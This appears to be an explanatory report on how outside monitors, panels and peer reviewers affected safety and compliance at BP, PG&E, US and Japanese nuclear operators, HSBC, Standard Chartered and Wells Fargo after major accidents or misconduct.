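On April 20, 2010, gas escaped from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and oil leaked into the sea for 87 days. Wilson had been in his job for three years, but it covered five refineries and gave him no authority to examine drilling operations.

BP's figures suggest that the confusion the Baker Panel had found at the refineries could easily have misled managers elsewhere. BP's company-wide recorded injury rate for employees fell from 0.40 per 200,000 hours worked (about a year's work for 100 full-time workers) in 2006 to 0.23 in 2009, and the rate for contractors fell from 0.55 to 0.43. By this measure, 2009 was BP's safest year since at least 2006, but a few months later the company had one of the worst industrial accidents in American history.

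Deepwater Horizon shows the danger of a narrow mandate, though it would be unfair to call it a failure of the panel's advice on refineries. The Chemical Safety Board had asked for a review of refineries because one had exploded, and BP set up a panel to match. Nobody assigned an outsider to check the rest of BP, even though several of the panel's findings, such as a short-term focus and weak follow-through, concerned habits that were not obviously limited to refineries. The panel even urged other companies in hazardous industries to check themselves for the same problems.

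A wider mandate might not have prevented the blowout. BP's internal investigators blamed a chain of mechanical failures, design faults and bad decisions at several companies, and an expert who visited rigs occasionally could have missed these problems. But an outsider could at least have asked how BP's drilling managers judged their risk of a major accident, which was the relevant question.

After the disaster, BP gave its own safety staff more power. It set up a central safety department with the authority to intervene in any technical operation. BP's *Sustainability Review* for 2011 reported that the department had close to 600 people. By the end of 2010, its auditors had demanded more than 12,000 corrective actions, and BP had completed about 9,900 of them. A year later, the auditors had demanded more than 16,000 in total, and BP had completed about 12,200. The number still open had grown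 from roughly 2,100 to 3,800. New audits may explain the increase, since they produce new work, and BP did not say how many of the actions were late.

Ernst & Young, which commented on the 2010 review for BP, noted that the company would start to report an action as overdue if it missed its original deadline, even if someone had since moved the date. Before that, managers may have been able to keep work off the overdue list by postponing it.

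BP's board of directors also changed. In 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety. Frank Bowman, the admiral from the Baker Panel, joined the directors' safety committee in November 2010, seven months after the blowout. The Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2016) recorded that BP had added several directors with relevant backgrounds and was still using an independent refinery expert. The agency closed its recommendation as met by acceptable alternative means, nine years after making it. This is one of the clearer lasting changes, and it fits Gallo and colleagues' finding that companies required to change their boards had fewer violations afterward.

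Starting in 2012, BP also had a second independent expert follow up the 26 drilling recommendations made by its internal investigators. In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal charges, including 11 counts of manslaughter, and to accept two monitors required by prosecutors for four years each. One examined process safety and risk management in deepwater drilling in the Gulf, and the other ethics and the company's code of conduct.

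The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had separately barred BP from new federal contracts. It lifted the ban in 2014 under a five-year agreement that added an independent auditor. BP's report to the EPA for 2015 covers its dealings with the monitors and attaches the auditor's findings (BP, 2016).

The outsiders' areas of responsibility show how closely each mandate followed the previous accident:

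| Outsider | What they could examine | What BP risked by ignoring them |
|---|---|---|
| Baker Panel | Five US refineries | Bad publicity |
| Texas City auditor | One refinery | Federal penalties |
| Wilson | The panel's recommendations at the five refineries | Critical public reports and questions from its directors |
| Drilling expert | 26 recommendations on drilling worldwide | Questions from its directors |
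| Plea monitors | Gulf drilling, and ethics | A breach of probation |
| EPA's auditor | Compliance with the 2014 agreement | Federal contracts |

BP has had no blowout on that scale since, but such accidents are too rare for that to reveal much about the monitors.

The next deaths from a major process accident at one of the original five refineries were at Toledo. On September 20, 2022, flammable liquid overfilled a vessel there, and vapor ignited after workers tried to drain it. The fire killed two brothers who worked at the refinery, Ben and Max Morrissey. The Chemical Safety Board found that operators had received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, too many to follow.

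The Texas City accident had also begun with an overfilled vessel, and Toledo was the refinery where the Baker Panel had seen a poor safety culture and no improvement. But the Toledo accident came 15 years after the panel's report, so it is better evidence that BP had not kept up the improvement, or had never completed it at Toledo, than that the panel's work had no effect in its early years. A longer test is difficult because BP sold Texas City and Carson in 2013 and its share of Toledo in 2023.

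### San Bruno and the court's monitor

PG&E's outside safety expert had the backing of a court. On September 9, 2010, one of the company's gas pipelines exploded under San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates pipeline accidents, traced the rupture to a defective weld in pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956 and wrongly recorded as seamless. PG&E took about an hour and a half to shut off the gas.

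In 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of five violations of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the accident investigation. In January 2017 the court fined the company $3 million, the most the law allowed; PG&E's annual revenue was about $17 billion. The court also put PG&E on probation for five years under an independent monitor, which mattered more than the fine. Mark Filip, a former federal judge and senior Justice Department official, led the monitor's team. Its mandate mainly covered gas pipeline safety and PG&E's ethics and compliance program.

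Fires started by power lines soon became the bigger danger. In October 2017, nine months after the sentence, dozens of fires burned across northern California. State investigators attributed many of them to PG&E's equipment, often because trees had hit its lines. In November 2018, a worn metal hook broke on a transmission tower that was nearly a century old. This started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

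William Alsup, the federal judge who had taken over the case, responded by using the probation to supervise the electrical network as well. In January 2019 he proposed that PG&E inspect its entire grid and remove every tree that could fall on a line before the next fire season. The company said this would cost between $75 billion and $150 billion. Alsup instead ordered PG&E only to obey existing laws on clearing trees and follow its own wildfire plan. He told the monitor to check that it did, and banned dividends until it complied. The ban had little immediate effect, because PG&E had stopped paying dividends in 2017 and was bankrupt by then.

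Under the wider mandate, the monitor's team inspected lines that PG&E's contractors had recently cleared and found many trees the contractors had missed. In 2020 Alsup ordered the company to record the age of the equipment on its transmission towers and to employ its own inspectors to check the contractors' work. He accepted a modified version after PG&E objected. The orders were sensible, but the one about old equipment came more than a year after the Camp Fire.

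PG&E's power lines continued to start fires. In September 2020, a pine fell on a line and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. The company acknowledged that its contractors might have marked that tree for removal two years earlier. In 2021, another tree on another PG&E line started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres. California's utilities regulator found that less than 5% of the work in PG&E's intensive tree-clearing program in 2020 was on the 20 power lines that the company itself ranked as most dangerous.

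When the probation ended in January 2022, Alsup published a closing assessment. By his count, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires while on probation, killing 113 people and destroying nearly 24,000 buildings. He called the company "a continuing menace to California" and acknowledged that he had failed to rehabilitate it. He particularly blamed its reliance on outside contractors to inspect lines and clear trees.

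Alsup, the federal judge overseeing PG&E's probation, could not force the company to change faster. A court cannot imprison a company, and it cannot easily close a utility that millions of people depend on for heat and light. A larger fine might have taken money from repairs or from fire victims. Federal law also generally limits probation to five years, so PG&E knew when its probation would end. Alsup often questioned the company's executives in public and demanded documents, but his only grid engineers were those the monitor could hire.

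The state continued the supervision through the California Public Utilities Commission, which had made an independent safety monitor a condition of PG&E's exit from bankruptcy. The consulting firm Filsinger Energy Partners began a five-year term as monitor in 2022. Its mandate has covered both gas and electricity from the start. It reports to the commission and publishes updates about twice a year on subjects such as aging equipment, inspection quality, and repair backlogs. The monitor cannot give PG&E orders, but the commission can fine the company and decides how much it may charge customers. The commission will keep both powers after the monitor is gone.

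The most striking improvement reported since then came from a technical change. After the Dixie Fire began, PG&E adjusted many of its lines to shut off within a fraction of a second when something touches them. The company reported 68% fewer ignitions on those lines in 2022 than its average for 2018 to 2020. This is PG&E's own figure, and weather affects it, but ignitions are frequent enough to track and closely connected to catastrophic wildfires. The monitor didn't invent the fast shutoff settings, but years of pressure from the judge, the regulator, prosecutors and fire victims may have made the company more willing to use them, even though they cause more power cuts.

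### Did the outsiders fail, or was their mandate too narrow?

Critics can point to Alsup's own verdict, the overdue work at Texas City and the deaths at Toledo. The outsiders' defenders reply that nobody should blame a refinery expert for a drilling accident, or a gas pipeline monitor for a forest fire. They can add that Alsup's figures count the damage done during his supervision but do not show how much would have occurred without that supervision. California was also in severe drought for much of that time.

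The defense is convincing for Deepwater Horizon and fairly convincing for the Camp Fire. It is less convincing for what came later. PG&E's monitor was inspecting tree clearance by 2020, but trees on PG&E's lines still started the Zogg and Dixie fires. At Texas City, hazards remained in a plant that BP's auditor had studied and that Wilson visited regularly. Outsiders at both companies found the right problems and told the right people. The companies then took years to do the work, partly because there was so much of it and partly because missing a deadline had few consequences until a regulator imposed a large penalty.

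The Baker Panel needed 15 months to examine five refineries, so a broader mandate to study all of BP's wells, pipelines and chemical plants as closely would have taken many years. It would have been faster to let the panel check whether its main findings also applied to a few other parts of the company. If managers at the five refineries mistook low injury rates for a sign of good process safety, perhaps a few weeks of interviews would have shown whether managers on drilling rigs did the same.

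## What changed nuclear operators after Three Mile Island and Fukushima?

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and a permanent institute that their operators founded probably contributed. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) appointed its own panel of experts. The panel criticized TEPCO bluntly but did not prevent serious security failures at its largest plant. In both countries, a regulator eventually had to keep a badly run plant closed.

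### An institute owned by the operators

In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped. A presidential commission put much of the blame on management and training, and by the end of the year U.S. utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

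Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) ever since, according to *The United States of America Tenth National Report*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the report in 2026, and it includes a chapter by INPO about itself. INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, which comes mainly from their dues. Utility chief executives fill most of its board. Operators therefore pay their own reviewer, as BP paid its independent expert, but no single operator can dismiss it.

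INPO visits each plant about every two years. For a full review, 18 to 25 people, some from other plants, compare the plant with written standards that often go beyond the law. They check areas such as maintenance, radiation protection and training, and watch operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and presents the results to the utility's chief executive in person. Between visits, its staff look for signs of decline in data that every plant submits.

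INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. Much of its leverage comes from peer pressure among chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 book based on more than a hundred interviews, describes annual meetings where INPO's president showed the chief executives every utility's score by name.

Insurance adds some financial pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities jointly own, receives INPO's evaluation reports, and the results affect each utility's premiums. If a utility still doesn't respond, INPO can go to the utility's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend the utility's membership. Suspension seems poorly suited to an unsafe plant, since INPO would presumably stop visiting it.

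### Why would operators police each other?

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* argues that an accident at the worst nuclear plant could close the best ones, because the public does not distinguish much between one company's reactors and another's. Operators also share some of the financial risk. If an accident costs more than the operator's own liability insurance covers, US law requires every other operator to contribute, up to a limit of more than $100 million per reactor.

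Each operator would prefer that the others pay for safety, so shared danger alone is not enough to make them all careful. INPO's scores reduce this problem by showing chief executives which of their peers is putting them at risk.

The arrangement may be harder to maintain as new companies arrive. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), INPO executive Jeff Place said that an accident at a newcomer's plant would hurt the whole industry. But INPO had little contact with some of the new developers, many of which are designing very small reactors.

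### The Peach Bottom affair

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a good test of INPO's influence because a confidential letter about it later became public. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote the letter to the directors of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, on January 11, 1988. The utility's president forwarded it to the NRC with a cover letter (Austin, 1988).

INPO found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant its lowest score, and Pate told the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low." The NRC fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for a series of operator errors, according to a later NRC document. The plant's INPO score improved slightly that autumn. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty.

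Those reports came from General Electric engineers whom the company had placed on each shift to make the operators more professional. The engineers had first told managers, without success. INPO had correctly identified weak supervision more than two years earlier, but its evaluators visited only occasionally, and the operators presumably stayed awake during those visits, while the engineers were there every day. The insurer, NEIL, had required access to INPO's reports since 1984, but this did not help much either, since the plant got its lowest score after that.

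INPO was more effective after the shutdown, when Philadelphia Electric was blaming the operators. The company's chief operating officer told Pate that an outside consulting firm had found problems only at the plant. The next day, the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems came from headquarters, and that he had clearly told the company this weeks earlier. Pate did not accuse either man of lying, but the episode shows that a company can easily misreport advice it has paid for, and that it helps if the advisor can also report to someone outside the company.

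In December 1987 the company also refused to let INPO see records of its internal investigation, but relented when Pate insisted. Interviews from the investigation described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

In his letter to the directors, Pate complained that nobody at headquarters seemed to have lost a job and predicted that moving the same managers into new positions would change little. He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin replied that the letter raised "no new substantive issues" but accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior management. By September the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 1988). Pate's letter probably hastened the change, although the NRC was keeping both reactors closed at the time. They did not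 restart until 1989.

Pate also thought the company was planning too much independent oversight. Its recovery plans included quality inspectors on every shift, an expanded review board and outside experts to advise the directors. Pate accepted that some of this was necessary, but thought the measures together would weaken the managers responsible for the plant and suggest that their superiors had no faith in them.

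### How much of the improvement is due to INPO?

In 1980, US reactors produced less than 60% of the electricity they would have produced by running at full power all year. By the early 2000s, the figure was about 90%. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC report, the median plant's availability was more than 93% at the end of 2024, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates were near record lows. Emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years.

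These figures measure reliability better than they measure meltdown risk, though the two are related because a plant with fewer equipment failures and scrams needs its safety systems less often.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Gallo and colleagues could compare companies with and without monitors, but every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so there is no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules and inspections after Three Mile Island. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits regulation and enforcement and traces the safety culture back to protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants.

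Experience would have brought some improvement anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes reactor risk as following a bathtub-shaped curve: it is high when a plant is new, falls as people find its faults, and rises again as parts wear out. Many American reactors were new in the 1970s and 1980s. Owners also had a strong financial motive to keep their reactors running. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses almost $1 million in revenue each day it is closed, and competition in electricity markets since the 1990s has left many owners to bear that loss themselves.

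INPO's work on particular problems is better evidence of its own effect. Between 1999 and 2003, serious failures of plants' main generators doubled. INPO began special visits in 2004, suspended them when performance improved, and resumed monitoring in 2016 when new problems appeared. Some of the improvement may have been regression to the mean, since INPO steps in when a trend looks bad. But INPO was still there to resume monitoring, unlike a court-appointed monitor whose term has ended.

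Neither INPO nor the NRC caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Overall, INPO probably spread lessons more widely and made weak operators improve faster than the NRC would have alone. It probably would have achieved much less without the NRC, which could close a plant whose managers ignored their peers.

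### The objection to secrecy

INPO keeps its scores and reports confidential because it thinks plant staff would otherwise be less frank. This is plausible, but confidentiality also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out its score. If one bad plant endangers the whole industry's reputation, as the hostage argument holds, every operator has a reason to fix that plant but also a reason to keep the public from hearing about it.

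If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. NRC staff may also observe some evaluations if the utility agrees. But in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from an advocacy group.

Secrecy also makes INPO's success hard to check. By 2030, INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events," which it regards as possible precursors of more serious ones. In its chapter, written in January 2025, INPO called this goal "proving to be challenging." A year later, Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual target every year. Both statements could be true, but outsiders lack the plant-by-plant data to judge.

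### TEPCO appoints its own critics

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people fled. In September 2012, TEPCO created the Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee. TEPCO's *Framework for the Nuclear Reform* (2012) describes the committee as an advisory body to the company's directors for "strictly monitoring" its reforms. Dale Klein, a former NRC chairman, led the committee, and Barbara Judge, a former head of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, was his deputy. The Japanese members included TEPCO's own chairman, in the early years, and a former prosecutor who had served on the parliamentary investigation of the accident.

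TEPCO had a commercial motive. It hoped outside oversight would win public support and help it restart its reactors, according to *TEPCO sets up 3rd-party panel to improve nuclear safety, win trust*, a news report from the time.

The committee was more than symbolic, though. On the day of its first meeting, in October 2012, TEPCO admitted for the first time that it could have avoided the disaster (The Christian Science Monitor, *Why Tokyo Electric Power didn't act on safety issues before tsunami*, 2012). In July 2013, TEPCO acknowledged that radioactive water was reaching the sea after denying it for weeks. Klein publicly told the company's executives that they seemed not to know what they were doing. He also questioned whether TEPCO had a plan at all (Tabuchi, *Delay in Disclosing Leaks at Fukushima Is Criticized*, 2013).

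The committee also held what Klein called a "less than friendly" meeting with TEPCO's leaders that month to demand a plan for the contaminated water. SEJ's *Tepco Urged to Manage Water Weeks Before Recent Leak* reports that 300 metric tons of it leaked a few weeks later. That was too soon to judge whether TEPCO had listened. But in 2015 the company admitted that it had known for months about another flow of contaminated rainwater into the sea, so public criticism had evidently not stopped it from disclosing problems late.

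### The security failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

The committee's tone became warmer. After the committee met in February 2020, the industry association JAIF reported that it had given TEPCO "high marks" for its progress. That September, an employee at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, used a colleague's identity card to get into a control room. Inspectors then found that TEPCO had left broken intruder detectors without adequate substitutes. In April 2021 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible. The ban lasted until December 2023.

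The committee's mandate covered safety culture, disaster prevention and communication. It did not specifically mention physical security, but guards who let the wrong person through and managers who tolerate broken alarms are signs of a poor safety culture. TEPCO responded with another panel, for security at the plant, which had held 23 meetings by January 2026, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *The 23rd meeting of the Expert Nuclear Security Assessment Committee* (2026). BP had also added outsiders to cover its most recent failure.

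In May 2024, a four-person team led by a member of the Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee spent five days checking whether the plant's Unit 7 was ready to restart. The committee's *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Station Unit 7 Restart Preparations Status Report* (2024) reports a healthy safety culture and no safety concerns, although about 40% of the operators had never run a working reactor. Its criticisms were minor, such as problems with taped signs. TEPCO's web page *International Observers and Nuclear Safety at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa* now quotes Klein as saying he was convinced the plant was ready.

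The restart also needed local consent. The governor of Niigata, the plant's prefecture, gave it in late 2025 and the prefectural assembly agreed, according to *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant Resumes Commercial Operation* (2026), a blog post. TEPCO started Unit 6 on January 21, 2026, a day late because an alarm had failed in a test. An electrical fault stopped the restart the next day, according to Energy Connects' *Tepco Plans Nuclear Reactor Restart Next Week, Kyodo Says* (2026). The reactor began commercial operation in April, about 50 days behind schedule. By June it was supplying power and had new filtered vents and equipment to prevent hydrogen explosions, according to Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*. The new vents and equipment are improvements, but they are weak evidence of the committee's influence because the reactor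 also had to meet stricter national rules.

### Who can send the outsiders home?

In August 2026 TEPCO's directors voted to disband the committee at the end of September. TEPCO wrote in *Disbandment of the Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee* (2026) that the committee had "fulfilled its objectives and role," but in the Japanese version, *原子力改革監視委員会の廃止について* (2026), it wrote only that the committee had largely done so. The company that the committee was supposed to monitor made the decision, about four months after the reactor returned to commercial service. Fourteen years is a long time for an advisory panel to last, though, and Klein may well have agreed that the work was finished.

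An American utility can't end INPO's visits without upsetting its insurer and every other operator, so INPO keeps its leverage after journalists lose interest. TEPCO's committee depended much more on publicity, and its position was strongest in 2013, when the leaks were in the news. But Klein could tell the public that TEPCO was failing, while INPO's warnings about Peach Bottom stayed private for years.

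Japan's operators founded a body similar to INPO, the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, in 2012, so the contrast between the two countries is only partial. The institute has assessed the training of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's operators, and unlike the committee, it does not depend on TEPCO's directors for its existence.

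## What did monitors change at banks, and what happens without them?

Monitors pushed HSBC and Standard Chartered to rebuild their controls against money laundering, but both banks kept missing suspicious payments while under monitoring. Wells Fargo also reformed slowly, but the Federal Reserve would not let it grow until it had finished. Boeing settled a criminal case in 2021 without a monitor, and in 2024 prosecutors found that it had broken the agreement. Outsiders' findings seem to have mattered most when an authority was prepared to penalize the company.

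### Inside the HSBC monitorship

HSBC, Europe's largest bank, promised US authorities in 2003 and again in 2010 that it would fix its controls against money laundering, according to *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine*, an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). In December 2012, the bank admitted that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through it and that it had handled payments for customers under US sanctions. It paid $1.9 billion and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors filed four charges, which they could pursue if they decided "in [their] sole discretion" that HSBC had broken the agreement, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017).

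The monitor was Michael Cherkasky, a former prosecutor, who also reported to the Federal Reserve and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). His team of almost 300 lawyers and accountants visited nearly a dozen countries and territories a year, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Money-laundering ring pushed $4billion through HSBC* (2021). On each visit, up to 35 people read the past year's policies, procedures and minutes, and asked to see accounts that looked suspicious.

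Cherkasky was formally entitled to see any records, facilities and employees he reasonably requested, but his authority came from the United States and most of the bank was elsewhere. BuzzFeed News reported that HSBC told his team it could not "dig around" in Swiss customers' accounts, and that the team asked the British regulator to intervene. In Sri Lanka, the team had to promise not to look at politicians' accounts, and then never got visas. At the Hong Kong business, which with its subsidiaries earned nearly half of HSBC's profits in 2015, employees were often called away just before their interviews.

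By April 2014 Cherkasky had reported that HSBC's customer data was unreliable, that its branches shared too little of it, and that its software for spotting suspicious transactions was weak. He recommended letting the bank cancel its top executives' entire bonuses if they failed to build an effective compliance program.

His next report, in January 2015, ran to more than a thousand pages. *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia on whether to release the report, repeats the prosecutors' summary of it. According to that summary, HSBC had made progress, but too slowly in its culture and technology. Some senior managers had pushed back against critical internal auditors until one audit report came out more favorable to their business. HSBC's leaders responded by seeking to reassign the people responsible and cut part of their bonuses. Without a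 monitor, regulators might never have learned of the episode.

The pace remained the main complaint. HSBC's annual report acknowledged that Cherkasky had "significant concerns" about the pace (University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, 2016). In a later annual review, he praised "commendable progress" but still could not certify that the bank could detect violations (American Banker's *HSBC Hasn't Adhered to Terms of U.S. Prosecution Agreement*). In March 2017, nine months before the agreement was due to end, prosecutors told the court that the remaining problems were "systemic".

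HSBC changed how it worked. Its financial crime staff grew from a few hundred people when it signed the agreement to about 5,000 five years later, and the bank told ICIJ it had invested more than $1 billion in compliance since 2015. The FCA fined HSBC in its *Decision Notice* (2021) but also credited the bank with "material progress", including a new system that checked data before it reached the monitoring software.

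### The fight over publishing the report

Most of what the public knows about Cherkasky's findings comes from summaries a judge demanded. When John Gleeson, a federal judge in New York, approved HSBC's agreement in 2013, he told prosecutors to file a progress letter every quarter. In 2015 he also made them give him the January report. A member of the public with a complaint against HSBC then asked to see it, and in January 2016 Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version.

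HSBC and the prosecutors both appealed. They argued that releasing the report would make bank employees less candid, show criminals where the controls were weak, and lead foreign regulators to stop cooperating. The appeals court reversed Gleeson's order in July 2017 without deciding whether redactions could address these concerns. It held that a judge has no authority to supervise a deferred prosecution agreement unless there is evidence of impropriety, so the report was not a court document that the public had a right to see. After the ruling, only prosecutors could act on the monitor's findings under the agreement.

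The journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed sued for the report in 2019 under the Freedom of Information Act. In January 2026, after privately reading the redacted version, a federal judge in Washington ruled that the Justice Department could withhold all of it. The judge thought further redactions would keep the report from helping criminals, and he doubted that faults from 2015 would still damage confidence in the bank. But he accepted that releasing any part could harm relations between monitors and foreign regulators. The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, filed by the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supported the department in July 2026, while an appeal was still pending (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Leopold v. DOJ*, 2026).

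The worry about foreign regulators is reasonable, because some let Cherkasky see client information only after he promised to keep it confidential, but it is a weaker reason to hide how many deadlines the bank missed. Business Standard's *HSBC is deemed slow to carry out changes* reported that the prosecutors' public summary in April 2015 was six pages long, and that people briefed on the full report found it more scathing. Elise Bean, who led the US Senate's investigation of HSBC, initially thought a monitor might work, but she told BuzzFeed News that "secret oversight and secret reports don't produce meaningful change."

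### What happened at HSBC while the monitor was there?

At the end of 2017, Cherkasky's team sent the Justice Department a letter that one person familiar with it called a "five-year compilation of errors". The public learned of the letter only when BuzzFeed News reported it in 2020. On December 11, 2017, the department announced that HSBC had met its obligations. Two months later, the bank told shareholders that Cherkasky had noted "significant progress" in his final report but had identified areas where HSBC was "not yet adequately managing financial crime risk".

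Prosecutors could have extended the agreement or pursued the charges. HSBC might have lost its license to operate in the United States if convicted, and this may have made the threat of prosecution too drastic to carry out. Two people told BuzzFeed News that the bank's compliance officials in New York used to joke that nobody would want anything to happen to Buffalo, where HSBC employed thousands of people.

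Some of what happened during those five years emerged later, when ICIJ and its partners obtained 73 leaked suspicious activity reports, which banks must file with the US Treasury when a transaction looks wrong. Between 2013 and 2017, HSBC's American staff filed reports on 16 shell companies that had moved nearly $1.5 billion through Hong Kong, but could not give basic facts such as who owned them. One former compliance officer said foreign branches usually ignored requests for this information.

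These reports record suspicions, not proven crimes, and HSBC filed tens of thousands of them a year, so the 73 leaked ones are not a representative sample. A bank that improves its controls should also file more of them. The more serious criticism is that HSBC kept some customers after reporting them. It first reported a suspected pyramid scheme called WCM777 in October 2013. In March 2014, US regulators obtained an order to freeze the scheme's money, but over the following week HSBC's Hong Kong branch let the scheme withdraw more than $7 million. Cherkasky had only started work in 2013, so this case is better evidence of how HSBC's controls worked when he arrived than when he left.

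The suspected laundering network that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism described is better evidence because it operated later. It received $4.2 billion in about 50,000 payments between 2014 and 2017, though some of that money may have been legitimate. HSBC's own investigators had found the network, and 60 of its main accounts were still open at the bank when they finished in April 2017. Former members of Cherkasky's team said nobody had told them about the network. HSBC replied that its discussions with the monitor were confidential, that it had cooperated fully, and that it reported suspected laundering to local authorities "as appropriate".

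One of the former team members said HSBC "waited to be asked". If the team members are right, the problem lay partly in the access clause. It entitled the monitor to whatever he reasonably requested, but he could not ask to see an investigation he didn't know about.

In December 2021 the FCA fined HSBC's main British bank £63.9 million for failings that lasted from March 2010 to March 2018, a period that included the whole monitorship. The bank had set some alert thresholds at levels that would almost certainly never catch anything. It had also failed to check whether its software was receiving complete data, so it monitored millions of transactions incorrectly or not at all. Cherkasky had correctly identified faults in the same kind of software by early 2014, but the bank had not finished fixing them when he left.

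Critics also point out that HSBC signed a second deferred prosecution agreement within weeks of the monitor's departure, and a third two years later. Both agreements covered misconduct from before the monitor arrived, so they are weaker evidence against the monitorship than they seem. The second concerned currency trades in 2010 and 2011, and the third concerned tax evasion through HSBC's Swiss bank up to 2010.

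### Standard Chartered pays for what its monitor found

Standard Chartered, another British bank with most of its business in Asia, had to pay within two years because of its monitor's findings. In August 2012 it paid $340 million to New York State's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) over transactions for Iranian customers. The regulator appointed the monitor itself, which mattered because a consultant working for the bank had earlier softened a report at the bank's request. The regulator chose Ellen Zimiles of the consulting firm Navigant, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Standard Charter to Pay $300 Million to Settle Charges Triggered by Monitor*.

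Zimiles reviewed Standard Chartered's software for flagging unusual payments and found that it had missed many potentially high-risk ones. American Banker's *Standard Chartered to Pay 300 Million on Unflagged Deals* traced the failure to a rulebook the bank wrote after the 2012 settlement. The rules contained many errors because the bank had not tested them properly before or after switching the system on. Standard Chartered could truthfully have reported adopting a new rulebook, and only someone who checked its results would have learned that it did not work.

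NYDFS (2014) fined the bank another $300 million that August. The bank also had to stop clearing, or settling, dollar payments through its New York branch for high-risk clients in Hong Kong, and it needed permission to open new dollar-clearing accounts. The monitor stayed for two more years.

HSBC's monitor had found weaknesses like Standard Chartered's in similar software at about the same time. The prosecutors' threat against HSBC was so drastic that they were unlikely to carry it out, whereas New York's regulator could choose a penalty that hurt Standard Chartered without putting it out of business. The *New York State Department of Financial Services’ Consent Order* for Standard Chartered stressed that the faulty system was only one part of the bank's controls and was separate from its sanctions screening.

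The penalty is good evidence that a monitor can have leverage, but not that the bank's controls became effective afterward. NYDFS's *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2019) was another settlement, over sanctions violations that had continued until 2014. Those violations mostly occurred during the period of weak controls, so we can't tell from them whether the bank relapsed after the second fine.

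### Why a growth cap makes delay expensive

Employees at Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts customers had not asked for. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve capped the bank's assets at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. To get the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to improve its governance and risk management and have an outside reviewer examine the work. The cap lasted more than seven years, and ThinkAdvisor called the punishment unprecedented in *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed* (2025).

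A fine costs the same whether a bank reforms in one year or seven. A growth cap becomes more expensive each year because the bank falls further behind the size it could have reached. If the bank starts with assets A, could have grown at a yearly rate g, and earns a profit of r on each dollar of assets, then in year t it loses roughly

lost profit = r × A × ((1 + g)^t − 1)

If Wells Fargo could have grown by 5% a year and earned 1% on its assets, the cap would have cost it about $1 billion in the first year, $4 billion in the fourth and $8 billion in the seventh, or about $30 billion in total. The true cost was probably lower, since a capped bank can drop its least profitable business to make room for something better. But on these assumptions, each month of delay in the seventh year would have cost more than $600 million. HSBC had almost the opposite incentive, because putting off an expensive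 computer system saved money and its agreement would end after five years unless prosecutors intervened.

### Did the cap or the reviewers change Wells Fargo?

Repairs under the cap were slow. The Federal Reserve originally expected the outside review by September 2018, but the bank reportedly did not submit the one that led to the cap's removal until September 2024. In March 2020, two years into the cap, a congressional staff report found that the bank's leaders had not given the repairs enough priority. The repairs seem to have gone better under Charles Scharf, who became chief executive in October 2019 and replaced most of the senior managers. The cap was probably one reason the bank needed a new chief executive, but angry legislators and other regulators were also pressing for change.

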